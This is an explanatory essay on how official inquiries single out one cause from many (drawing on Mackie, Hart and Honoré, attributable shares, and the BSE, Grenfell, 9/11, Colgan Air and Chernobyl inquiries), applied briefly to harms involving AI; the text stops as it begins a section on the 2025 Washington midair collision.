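# How official inquiries settle on a single cause for multi-causal disasters, and what that means for AI harms

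## What does it mean to call one factor the cause?

After a plane crash, a bank failure or a deadly fire, somebody usually orders an inquiry, an official or commissioned investigation that reports publicly on why things went wrong. Commissions, accident boards, regulators, central banks and companies all hold them. Most of the events they investigate have several causes, each necessary for the harm to happen as it did. Yet the public often remembers a single factor, the dominant cause. The others become contributing factors, conditions that made the event more likely or worse, which a report lists without identifying any of them as the main cause.

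The same narrowing can happen to harms that involve artificial intelligence. An AI system seldom does damage alone, since people build it, other people choose to use it, and often someone is responsible for checking what it does. Whether people classify a lost job, a market loss, a death or a security breach as an AI harm, a human error or bad management depends partly on the evidence and partly on how they choose one cause from the many that were necessary. Philosophers call that choice causal selection, and they have argued since at least the nineteenth century about whether it has any rational basis.

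### The counterfactual test

Before anyone can choose among causes, they need a way to identify which factors were causes. The usual method is the counterfactual test, which means asking whether the harm would have happened, or been as bad, without a given factor. Lawyers call this the "but for" test. The philosopher J. L. Mackie made it central to his account of the ordinary idea of causation in *The Cement of the Universe* (1974). According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a summary on a University of Notre Dame website, an event x is necessary in the circumstances for an event y if x and y are distinct, both occurred, and y would not have occurred in those circumstances without x.

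Far too many factors pass this test. In *Cause and Norm*, the philosophers Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) describe a student who fails an exam after a night of drinking. She would not have failed if she had drunk less, but she also would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, so the lion's absence passes the test too. Oxygen passes it for every house fire, yet fire reports do not normally mention oxygen. People who name "the cause" must therefore be using more than this test.

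Inquiries often sort the factors by time. The trigger is the last event before the harm, and the underlying conditions are whatever let it do damage. The epidemiologists Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use a light switch to explain the appeal of the trigger. Flipping the switch works only if the building has power, the wiring is sound and the bulb is good, yet people think of the switch as the one cause because it acts last and the light comes on at once. They forget the wiring until the switch fails to work. Rothman and Greenland also describe a person whose balance never recovered from a head injury and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice caused the fracture together, and coming last does not make the ice any more of a cause.

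### The short circuit and the house fire

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, asked what experts mean when they report that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was not sufficient either, since the house would not have burned if there had been nothing flammable nearby or a sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie's answer was that the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough for a fire, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. He called a factor like the short circuit an inus condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set that is itself *unnecessary* (other sets could have burned the house) but *sufficient*.

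Let P be the house fire, A the short circuit, X the other conditions that together with A are enough to start the fire, and Y all the other sets of conditions that would be enough. A is an inus condition of P when "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. An expert who says that A caused P usually means that A is at least an inus condition of P, that A occurred, that X was also present, and that no set in Y was complete. Much of the work in a fire investigation goes into the last claim, because the experts have to trace the fire's course and rule out other starts.

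The formula gives the short circuit no special place, since the missing sprinkler and the flammable material are inus conditions too. Mackie argued that experts still name the short circuit because every causal question has a background, which Mackie called the causal field. The short circuit explains why this house burned today and not on other days, because the sprinkler was missing on those days too. The missing sprinkler may explain why this house burned when a neighbour's house with the same electrical fault did not. Mackie gave the example of a man with skin cancer. A dose of radiation may be the cause if the comparison is with the man's earlier life. If the comparison is with other men who had the same dose, radiation cannot be the cause, and the explanation must be something particular to this man. Mackie conceded that the choice of which features go into the background is generally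 arbitrary.

Both the counterfactual test and Mackie's account have trouble with cases that philosophers call overdetermined. In one example, lightning strikes a barn full of straw at the same moment, and in the same place, as a tramp throws down a burning cigarette. The barn would have burned without either one, because the other was enough to set it alight. Mackie thought that the ordinary concept of a cause does not clearly settle such cases.

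### Abnormal conditions, voluntary acts and broken rules

John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions, and that nobody has the right to call only one of them the cause. More than a century later, the philosopher David Lewis called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss the principles behind it.

Lawyers need a stricter account of what counts as the cause, because a court has to decide whether a particular defendant caused a particular harm. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (second edition, 1985) that common sense has two main guides to identifying a cause, one of which is abnormality. Oxygen is a mere condition of an ordinary fire, but it would be the cause of a fire in a part of a factory that is normally kept free of oxygen. What counts as abnormal depends on who is asking. A peasant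 may attribute a famine to drought, while a world food authority, which expects droughts, may attribute it to a government's failure to build up reserves.

Their other guide is voluntary human action. If a smoker drops a lit cigarette in the bracken and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, Hart and Honoré hold that the stranger caused the resulting forest fire and the smoker did not. This is because people tracing a harm backwards generally stop when they reach a free, deliberate and informed act. If an ordinary breeze had revived the flames instead, people would have traced the fire back to the smoker.

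Later experiments support the part about abnormality. In one, by Joshua Knobe and B. Fraser, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are not, though both do. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. The two acts made the same physical contribution. But on a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, while agreement that the assistant caused it averaged 2.8.

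Respondents may have been blaming the professor rather than judging what caused the problem. Hitchcock and Knobe tried to separate blame from causation in a survey of 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. In one story, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a risky drug, a pharmacist approves it in the normal way, and the patient recovers. Nobody can be to blame for a recovery, yet respondents rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause than the pharmacist's, 3.9 against 2.5. In another story, a machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Respondents rated the red wire 4.9 and the black wire 2.7, although people don't blame wires. The philosophers showed the same pattern as everyone else, which suggests that training does not remove the tendency.

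The experiments used very simple stories with one unusual factor in each. Real disasters tend to involve several broken rules, so the experiments do not settle which one an inquiry will choose. The doctor's rating of 3.9 is also roughly neutral on a seven-point scale, so the result shows which factor people saw as more of a cause, not how sure they were. The experiments do support a narrower prediction, that a person or part that broke a rule is more likely to be seen as the cause than a design, a budget or a law that everybody had come to regard as normal.

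### Why the shares do not add up

Measuring the effect of each factor may not settle which one mattered more. Suppose a town on a river has two weaknesses, a neglected flood wall (A) and a warning system that sends its alerts late (B). The town's expected loss in a severe flood is 10 million with neither weakness, 40 million with A alone, 15 million with B alone and 100 million with both. A severe flood comes while both weaknesses are present, and an inquiry asks which mattered more.

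A factor's attributable share is the part of the harm that would disappear without that factor. With a sound wall, the expected loss would have been 15 instead of 100, so the bad wall's attributable share is 85%. With prompt warnings, the loss would have been 40, so the late warning's share is 60%. The shares add up to 145% because both include the loss that arises only when the two factors are present together. Of the 100, the town would have lost 10 anyway, the bad wall adds 30 by itself, the late warning adds 5 by itself, and the combination adds the remaining 55. Fixing either factor would prevent that 55.

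To make the shares add up, somebody has to decide how to assign the 55. The most natural way is to follow the order of events. The wall crumbled over many years, which raised the expected loss from 10 to 40. Then, on the night, the warning went out late and raised it from 40 to 100. By this method, the late warning caused 60 of the 90 in excess damage, which makes the trigger the dominant cause. If the warning system had decayed over the years and the wall had cracked on the night, the same method would have assigned 85 to the wall and 5 to the warning.

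The Shapley method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to value each player's part in a game, avoids this by averaging each factor's contribution over both orders of arrival. The wall gets the average of 30 and 85, which is 57.5, and the warning gets the average of 5 and 60, which is 32.5. These sum to 90 because the method in effect splits the 55 equally between them.

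| Question | A, the neglected wall | B, the late warning |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm would this factor have added alone? | 30 | 5 |
| How much less would the town have lost without it? | 85 | 60 |
| How much did it add, in the order in which things happened? | 30 | 60 |
| How much did it add on average over both orders? | 57.5 | 32.5 |

The wall ranks first on three of the four questions, by very different margins, and the warning ranks first on the question that reads most like a story. The claim that "the wall was 64% responsible" (57.5 out of 90) depends on the choice to halve the 55, which is a convention, though the claim would sound like a measurement.

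The geneticist Lewontin (1974), writing about genes and environment in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that once causes interact, it makes no sense to assign each of them a share of a single event. If two people build a wall by laying bricks side by side, anyone can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick doesn't show how much of the wall each person built. Shapley's method does not refute this, because a fair rule for dividing something up doesn't show who produced how much of it. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes Lewontin's point as widely accepted for single cases, but adds that one factor may well account for more of the variation across a whole population than another. Lewontin distrusted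 even the population figures, because the variation that one factor seems to explain depends on how the other factor is distributed in that population.

The flood example shows the same dependence. A sound wall saves an average of 35.5 per flood if warnings run late in one flood out of ten, and 79.5 if they run late in nine out of ten.

Epidemiologists use causal pies, a model that Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976, to show how causes combine. Each pie is one complete mechanism for producing a disease, each slice is a component cause, and the disease begins when any pie is complete. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer: 1 case per 100,000 person-years among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. Among people who do both, 75% of cases are attributable to smoking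 and 67% to alcohol. These shares add up to 142% because a case that needed both causes counts toward each. The total can be higher with more causes, and it has no upper limit.

In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other factors already accounted for most cancer, leaving too little for occupational causes. This reply was wrong because one case of cancer can depend on both smoking and asbestos, so the shares attributable to different causes can add up to more than 100%. People make the same mistake about disasters when they reason that if one factor explains most of the damage, another can explain only what is left.

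The same paper gives a second example, a strain of chicken that develops yellow shanks if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow shanks in only one of them and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed, concludes that the trait comes from diet. Each has correctly identified what makes the difference on that farm, but yellow shanks have no dominant cause.

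### When each failure was necessary

Accidents like the barn fire, with two causes that would each have been enough, may be rare in practice. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, designed a system for tracing responsibility when several robots and AI agents do harm together. To ground the design, they compiled 42 public records of robot accidents, largely from US workplace-safety agencies. They attributed 11 to a single wrong command, 11 to an omitted safeguard, 7 to a machine that started unexpectedly during maintenance, 6 to commands that never took effect or protections that somebody had defeated, 6 to mixed failures and 1 to an error passed down a chain of instructions. They found no case of overdetermination. Every accident with more than one failure was conjunctive, meaning that it would not have happened if any one of the failures had been absent.

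The collection is small, and many of its narratives reflect the descriptive habits of the inspectors who wrote them, so it cannot show that overdetermined accidents never happen. The pattern is still plausible, because engineers add barriers so that one failure will not hurt anyone, and when people do get hurt, it tends to be because several barriers were not working.

If the pattern holds more widely, the counterfactual test will almost never single out one cause in an accident with several failures, because each failure passes the test and has an attributable share of 100%. Du and Chen grade responsibility on a formal scale from 0 to 1, where each necessary failure scores 1 and two failures that would each have sufficed score one half apiece. The scores need not add up to any particular total. To tell the parties apart, Du and Chen also have to ask whether each one had a duty and broke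 it. In one of their model accidents, a person walks into a robot's path, the robot carries out a legitimate command to move, and a supervisor who should have ordered a halt does not. Both the command and the missing halt were necessary for the accident, but only the supervisor breached a duty. Their formal system therefore relies on much the same consideration that influenced the people who read about the pens.

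Language models, like people, can be too quick to name a culprit. Du and Chen gave open-weight models, from a generation well behind the current frontier, simulated accidents in which nobody had done anything to cause the harm, and told them that "none" was an acceptable answer. The models named someone in every run.

### The case for naming one cause anyway

Some investigators must name a cause. US law, for example, requires the National Transportation Safety Board to determine the probable cause of the air crashes it investigates. But there is also a good argument for naming one cause voluntarily. Hitchcock and Knobe think that singling out one cause is useful because it directs attention to the factor worth changing. A full causal account includes every factor that someone could in principle have altered, but people who have to prevent the next accident need a much shorter list.

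They defend picking the abnormal factor roughly as follows. Normal conditions will recur, so a remedy that leaves them alone and corrects the abnormal factor will work in other cases too. If the abnormal factor is also bad, fixing it is better than making something good worse to compensate. Restoring a system to its design is also usually safer than improvising around the fault. If Lauren forgets to oil a machine and it breaks down, the factory could have Jane oil it instead, but Jane has other work, and no one knows what else will go wrong when she leaves it. Rothman and Greenland give a more basic reason, that people can prevent harm without a complete account of its causes. Blocking one slice of a causal pie prevents every case that needed that slice, even if the other slices are unknown.

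In the flood example, a new wall might cost 90 and better warnings 5. In a single severe flood, the wall would save 85, which is less than it costs, while the warnings would save 60, which is far more than they cost. The town should therefore act on the warnings, even though the wall leads on most of the measures. An inquiry that called the late warning the cause would be using a defensible shorthand for "the thing to fix". In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed something close to this for the law, where the party that caused a harm is the one that could have avoided it most cheaply.

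Hitchcock and Knobe accept that people's choices will not always land on the best remedy. Those choices are most likely to go wrong when they focus on a rule that people will keep breaking. A tired operator's slip stands out as abnormal, but the next tired operator will slip too, and the lasting repair may be to change equipment that nobody thinks of as odd. The defence also assumes that only one factor can be changed. If the town could afford both repairs but its inquiry named only the warnings, the town would still expect to lose 40 in the next flood, when making both repairs would have reduced that to 10.

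## Why do inquiries reduce many causes to one?

Some causes drop out before an inquiry begins, because the people who appoint it decide what it may examine and who will examine it. This happens even though inquiry members usually know that the disaster had several causes, and have more time and better evidence than most people who form a view about it.

### The mandate and the panel

An inquiry's terms of reference are the written mandate that defines what it may examine. In July 2003, the British government asked a senior judge, Lord Hutton, to investigate the circumstances surrounding the death of David Kelly. Kelly, a scientist who advised the Ministry of Defence, was the source of a BBC story that the government had exaggerated the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Hutton decided that the reliability of the intelligence lay outside his mandate, so poor intelligence could not appear among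 the causes of the affair, whatever part it had played. His January 2004 report largely cleared the government and criticised the BBC's editorial controls. The political scientist Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2006) notes in *If They Get It Right* that the mandate and Hutton's reading of it became a major part of the public argument about the report.

Governments also choose the panel. *Britain's 'favoured response' to crises* (Critch, 2023) traces modern British inquiries to the Marconi scandal, shortly before the First World War, when a committee of MPs investigated allegations of government corruption and split strictly along party lines. That split discredited investigations by MPs, and later governments turned to outsiders, most often judges. Serving or retired judges chaired about two-thirds of the notable British inquiries between 1990 and 2005.

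Judges who lead inquiries tend to think about causes as a court would. Lord Phillips, a judge, led the inquiry into BSE, or mad cow disease, which spread through British cattle from the mid-1980s, most probably through feed made from ground-up meat and bone, and later infected people. In *Restoring reason*, the science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff shows that the inquiry was most confident when it found that officials and their advisers had departed from common sense. It criticised an expert group for trying to protect only babies from the riskiest parts of infected cattle that did not yet look ill. It was much more hesitant to criticise individual officials who had made mistakes in good faith, and warned that anyone hoping for villains would be disappointed. The inquiry was asking whether people had acted reasonably, as a judge would in a negligence case. A panel of economists might have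 spent more time on why farmers fed meat and bone to cattle.

### The investigators' model and where they stop

Investigators also bring their own assumptions about how accidents happen, which safety researchers call an accident model. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight manuals that organisations give to their accident investigators. All eight relied on complex linear models, in which several lines of causes, some of them long-standing, combine to produce the accident. The manuals told investigators to consider people, technology, organisations and information. The paper concluded that the causes an investigation finds reflect the model it started with. Because the study examined manuals, it shows what investigators are told to look for, and a good investigator may go further. But readers of a finished report will have trouble telling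 whether the investigator did, because investigators rarely make their model explicit, according to an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE).

For example, Sulitzeanu-Kenan cites Elliott and McGuinness, who found that a series of inquiries into British football disasters used the idea of "hooliganism", which drew attention away from crowd safety. If investigators expect violent fans to be the problem, they will collect evidence about fans.

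The counterfactual test does not settle how far back an inquiry should trace a disaster's causes. In December 1984, water got into a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the tank released a toxic gas that killed up to 3,500 people almost at once. Union Carbide, the American parent company, maintained that a disgruntled employee had let the water in deliberately. Others went further back, to negligence by the company, to failures by the Indian state, which owned almost half of the subsidiary that ran the plant, or to a world economy that let multinationals run dangerous plants in poor countries. Whether the sabotage happened is disputed, but the explanations are otherwise compatible, and each could pass the counterfactual test. They differ in how far back they go. Union Carbide's version stopped at a deliberate act, which is where Hart and Honoré said people usually stop.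 The company settled for $470 million in 1989, but Jasanoff found on a visit in 2004 that people in Bhopal still did not agree on who was responsible.

### Causes that someone can fix

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel added a second principle, that the causes investigators identify typically become the problems to fix. The fixes that seem feasible probably also influence which causes investigators identify. Investigators who know that nobody is going to rebuild an industry have a reason to name a smaller cause. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) argues that considerations other than an accident's causes also influence what investigators recommend, and points to earlier research on cognitive and political biases.

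The fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017, shows how a fixable cause can draw attention away from the others. By the spring of 2019, the public inquiry had heard evidence that the tower's exterior cladding was combustible, that fire broke through into other flats, that front doors did not close behind people as they fled, and that the smoke ventilation did not work as intended. It had also heard that the tower lacked the pipe that should have carried water to the top and that firefighters could not take control of the lift. Firefighters also kept telling residents to stay in their flats after the fire had spread too far for that advice to be safe. The Bennett School's *Learning from Grenfell* (2019) criticizes commentators for taking little interest in most of this. The government had banned the cladding, which let people treat the lesson as learned.

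The cladding on Grenfell Tower deserved special attention. The inquiry's first report, in 2019, identified it as the principal reason the flames spread so fast, and removing it from other towers was urgent. The final report, in 2024, blamed decades of failure by central government and the construction industry, along with dishonesty by manufacturers. In this case the focus narrowed to one cause mostly outside the inquiry, and before it had finished.

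### The 9/11 Commission and the need to agree

Panels that want to issue a unanimous report have to find causes that every member will accept. The US Congress and president set up the 9/11 Commission in 2002 to investigate the previous year's terrorist attacks. Its five Republican and five Democratic members agreed unanimously on its 2004 report. The commission described failures of policy, capabilities, management and imagination, as well as weaknesses in airline security. But, as Jasanoff recounts, it treated problems in the intelligence system as the major reason for the surprise, particularly the barriers to sharing information between the FBI and the CIA. As a remedy, it proposed a single director to bring together intelligence from fifteen agencies.

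The federal judge Richard Posner objected that this remedy did not follow from the Commission's own analysis. He thought the clues had stayed scattered because there was too much information for any database or network to handle, and because agencies had to guard secrets against moles and hoarded information for the power it gave them. He thought a new director would not change any of this. He preferred more specific measures, such as secure cockpit doors, better screening of passengers and baggage, tighter border controls and better plans for evacuating buildings.

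One explanation for the Commission's choice is that its members had to agree. Ernest May, a Harvard historian who advised the Commission, wrote in *When Government Writes History* (2005) that collective drafting had produced passages that balanced criticism of each administration with praise, some of it undeserved. He also wrote that the commissioners considered American foreign policy too controversial to discuss, except in recommendations about the future. The Commission's leaders, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, describe one such dispute in *Without Precedent* (2006). Some members did not want to list US support for Israel as a root cause of al-Qaeda's hostility, because that would imply that the United States should reconsider the policy.

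Poor coordination between agencies was easier to accept because both the Clinton and Bush administrations had run the same agencies, so neither party had to take most of the blame. That does not prove that bargaining produced the finding. Posner blamed "herd thinking" and a taste for central planning, and Jasanoff links the finding to an American belief that open information is the basis of good policy. A single case is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, though May's account has the advantage of being first-hand.

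Members of an inquiry may also disagree about the cause. The US commission on the 2008 financial crisis published dissents alongside its main report. Dissents at least show readers that the choice of cause was open to argument, which they might not learn from a unanimous report.

### The legal duty to find a probable cause

Section 1131 of Title 49 of the US Code requires the National Transportation Safety Board to establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of aircraft accidents and some other transport accidents. The law does not limit the Board to one factor, but the Board usually writes a short statement that gives one main failure, or a few linked ones, as the probable cause and then lists contributing factors.

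In February 2009, a Colgan Air airliner stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the captain's inappropriate response to the stick shaker, a device that warns pilots of an approaching stall. It listed as contributing factors the crew's failure to monitor the plane's speed and to follow the rule against idle conversation at low altitude, the captain's poor management of the flight, and the airline's inadequate procedures for choosing a speed in icy conditions. Investigators thought fatigue had probably impaired both pilots but could not tell how much it had mattered. The Board's chair, Deborah Hersman, wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor, but her colleagues outvoted her.

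The probable cause in this case was also the trigger, but the finding did not prevent action on the other factors. In 2010, Congress passed a law that raised the experience required of airline pilots and ordered new rules on fatigue, a factor left off the list. The formal finding mattered less than it might have because the report's full account was public and the victims' families drew on all of it in their lobbying.

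### Stone's four causal stories

Once a report is out, politicians, companies and lawyers can retell it as they like. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted the main ways of doing so by whether the action behind a harm was purposeful or unguided, and whether its consequences were intended or unintended.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
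|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: somebody meant to do harm, or did it knowingly | Inadvertent cause: carelessness, neglect or unforeseen side effects |
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: machines, or people following a routine, carry out somebody else's plan | Accidental cause: nature, bad luck or a machine that breaks down |

*Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, gives floods as an example of an accidental cause and companies that put profits ahead of pollution control as an example of an intentional one.

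Politicians compete to move an event from one category to another because each category gives different people the duty to pay, apologise or change something. Suppose the town from the previous section floods. If people see the flood as bad luck, the victims can hope for sympathy and emergency aid. If they decide that the council neglected the wall, the victims can demand compensation and the opposition can demand resignations. If it turns out that councillors knew the wall would fail and spent the money elsewhere, there may be a criminal case. The flood is physically the same in all three situations. The struggle over which explanation people accept is called a framing contest.

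Walop (2020) explains in *Keys to the Game*, a master's thesis on Dutch accident reports, that people accused of causing a harm usually favour the accidental or inadvertent story, while their accusers favour the mechanical or intentional one. Bhopal is a partial exception, because Union Carbide told an intentional story that blamed one of the plant's workers. Accused parties will apparently accept any of the four stories if it blames someone else.

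Stone's scheme also suggests how people may argue about AI. If an AI system does damage, its maker can blame a malfunction (an accidental story) or call the damage an unforeseen side effect (an inadvertent story). A critic can reply that the system did what its maker built it to do (a mechanical story).

A report that describes several causes does not prevent this competition. The Dutch Safety Board has no power to assign blame, and its reports describe many interacting factors. In October 2017, it reported on a mortar accident that had killed two Dutch soldiers in Mali, and criticised safety at every level of the defence organisation. Parliament debated the report a day later, several parties blamed the defence minister, and she resigned. Four months earlier, the Board had reported on a ship's crew member crushed between two containers in the port of Moerdijk, and no political debate followed.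 Walop compared nine of the Board's reports, six of which had set off political blame games. All six concerned accidents in what Walop calls public space, where a public authority is responsible, and none of the other three did. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a blame game is much more likely when there is a politician to blame.

### Do ministers use inquiries to escape blame?

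Blame avoidance is what officials or firms do to keep from being held responsible for a harm. R. Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that it is a dominant motive in politics, because voters notice losses more than gains. Appointing an inquiry could help a minister avoid blame by taking the issue out of daily politics, delaying a reckoning until the public is less angry or an election has passed, and making it harder for parliamentary committees or prosecutors to investigate. It may also imply that the minister is not a suspect. Michael Heseltine, a former deputy prime minister, was fairly open about this use of inquiries when MPs asked him in 2004 what makes one successful. Critch quotes him as answering that allegations about ministers are "where you start".

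Sulitzeanu-Kenan tested whether the tactic changes what people think. In July 2004, 474 UK citizens read a news story about an invented arthritis drug that the Department of Health had approved and then been slow to withdraw. The invented drug was based on Opren, a real drug withdrawn in 1982 after 83 deaths. The analysis excluded the roughly 16% of respondents who failed simple questions about the story.

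In the first experiment, half of the respondents also read that the health minister had appointed a senior judge to investigate. Their ratings of the minister's responsibility did not detectably differ from those of the other respondents (p = .95). Overall, respondents held the drug-safety agency most responsible (8.05 out of 10), then the department (7.11) and the minister (6.05). Having an agency between the minister and the decision seemed to protect the minister more than an inquiry did.

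In the second experiment, respondents read an evaluation that either cleared or criticised the department, and were told that it came from either the judge's inquiry or a politician's speech. Criticism raised the responsibility score from 6.97 to 7.69, with no significant difference between the judge and the politician. Respondents found the judge more credible, but mainly when the evaluation was critical.

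| Source of the evaluation | Credibility when it cleared the department (out of 10) | Credibility when it criticised the department (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Politician's speech | 3.85 | 3.77 |
| Judge's inquiry | 4.13 | 6.22 |

Sulitzeanu-Kenan calls this conditional credibility and thinks Hutton's experience was similar. The press praised Hutton during the hearings, when many people expected him to criticise the government, and attacked him when he did not.

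The drug story made the department look bad, and respondents rated the critical version as more accurate, so some may have been judging the evidence sensibly. The experiment also compared criticism with exoneration and did not test whether people prefer one cause to several. Still, it suggests that a panel that wants to be believed has a reason to find somebody at fault, which would discourage it from concluding that many people each made small, understandable mistakes.

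Even if an inquiry does not reduce blame, ministers may benefit from the delay or from keeping other investigators away. A survey taken straight after people read one article cannot measure those benefits. *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame* (2010), Sulitzeanu-Kenan's later study, examined ministers' decisions instead, using British press coverage from 1984 to 2003 to compare events that led to an inquiry with a random sample drawn from 620 that did not. Short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision. The evidence is observational, so other differences between the events could explain part of the pattern. But if the finding is right, the disasters that get an official explanation are not a representative sample, and anyone who studies only inquiries will miss the disasters that ministers preferred not to examine.

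None of this shows that ministers dictate inquiries' findings. Tony Blair's new Labour government ordered the BSE inquiry into events that had mostly taken place under its Conservative predecessors, so it had little blame to avoid, yet Phillips still declined to single out villains. Critch also cites case studies that contradict the claim that inquiries automatically repeat the government's version of events.

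### Do governments learn from inquiries anyway?

Even a narrow finding can be useful if somebody acts on it. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, found in 2017 that select committees of MPs had fully followed up only six of the 68 public inquiries held since 1990, according to the Bennett School. This figure measures only whether MPs checked what the government had done, so governments may have acted on some of the other 62.

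Alastair Stark, a political scientist, gives a more favourable account in *Policy learning and the public inquiry* (2019). Stark compared four inquiries held after crises in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and found that they led governments to learn and to change policy, to varying degrees. Stark also argues that many of the sceptics' studies look at one inquiry through secondary sources, and that they tend to insinuate that governments control inquiries without properly showing it. Critch largely agrees with that criticism.

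Stark's four cases are better evidence than one, but they are still few, and Critch questions whether they belong together. One was a royal commission on bushfires in the Australian state of Victoria, and another, Britain's Pitt Review of the 2007 floods, was an independent panel. What holds for one kind of body may not hold for the other, or for an inquiry into a political scandal. Stark has also written about inquiries that failed to produce reform. The safest reading is that inquiries can produce learning, but nobody yet knows how often they do.

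A government can also learn from an inquiry without learning about all the causes of a disaster. After the Phillips inquiry reported on BSE, the British government abolished the agriculture ministry, whose culture of secrecy the inquiry had criticised, and gave its work to other bodies. Jasanoff counts this as serious reform, but argues that it left in place the British habit of trusting experienced public servants to judge risks on everyone's behalf, which the inquiry had seen as a virtue.

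## What happens when several inquiries study the same accident?

When two bodies investigate the same accident, any difference between their findings has to come from the investigators rather than the event. They may have had different evidence or mandates, or more to lose from one answer than from another. The comparison is imperfect because a later inquiry usually knows more and has read the earlier report.

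### Chernobyl in 1986 and 1992

On 26 April 1986, a power surge during a turbogenerator test destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. That August, Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident in Vienna at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. They blamed an unlikely combination of rule violations by the operators and the people who had authorised the test.

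The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA, accepted most of this in the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1. The group prepared the report jointly with the Soviet experts. It criticised the reactor's design and recommended that nuclear plants be as far as possible invulnerable to operator error, but it gave great prominence to the operators' violations.

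Six years later, the same group revised its account in INSAG-7, the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). Several of the actions it had called violations had not broken any rules.

| What the operators did | The group's view in 1986 | The group's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Blocked the emergency cooling system | A violation | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so. It did not affect the accident |
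| Blocked the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | Normal procedure at low power. The shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| Left too few control rods in the core | A violation | Still a violation, but the operators probably did not know the figure and did not understand its full importance for safety |

The claim about 700 megawatts had rested on what Soviet experts told the group in conversation. The computer that worked out the control rod figure was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to do so.

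The most important new information was about a flaw in the rods that drop into the core to stop the reaction. In 1986 the group already knew that the reaction in Chernobyl's type of reactor, the RBMK, can speed up when cooling water turns to steam, producing more heat and more steam, but it did not know about the flaw in the rods. A length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbs neutrons, and when the rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. Water absorbs some neutrons too, so when the rod started down and the graphite pushed the water out, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Nearly all the rods were fully raised that night, so an emergency shutdown could have increased the power.

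Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest this publicly. Some had tried to reproduce the surge from the Soviet data, found that steam alone did not easily account for it, and looked for another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. A Soviet commission later reported that engineers had noticed it in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief design engineer had told the other plants and promised changes, but never made them.

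The two reports therefore differ mainly because of who held the evidence. The Soviet delegation spoke for the state that had designed, built and run the reactor, and the group later wrote that its first account would certainly have been different if the delegation had revealed the flaw in Vienna. But the group had also not looked very hard. It found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop alternatives, though it recognised that others were possible. An article in Nuclear Engineering International suggests a motive, which is that Western nuclear experts were trying to convince an anxious public that such an accident could not happen at home. Blaming reckless operators at an unusual foreign reactor made that easier.

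The group still faulted the operators after considering the new evidence. When they could not raise the reactor to the 700 megawatts the test required, they went ahead at 200 and changed the procedure on the spot, which the group still considered reprehensible. The group had coined the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report to criticise how the plant was run, and it now applied the same criticism to the Soviet organisations that designed and regulated reactors.

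The group thought the rods had probably been decisive but would not say so for certain. A failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have started an almost identical accident, and the group asked whether it mattered which weakness had started this one. It didn't matter for preventing another accident, because all the weaknesses needed fixing. It mattered more to the plant's managers, several of whom a Soviet court had convicted in 1987. After the revision, a critic argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the group was still wrong about the state of the cooling water as it entered the core.

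### The Washington midair collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight collided with an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

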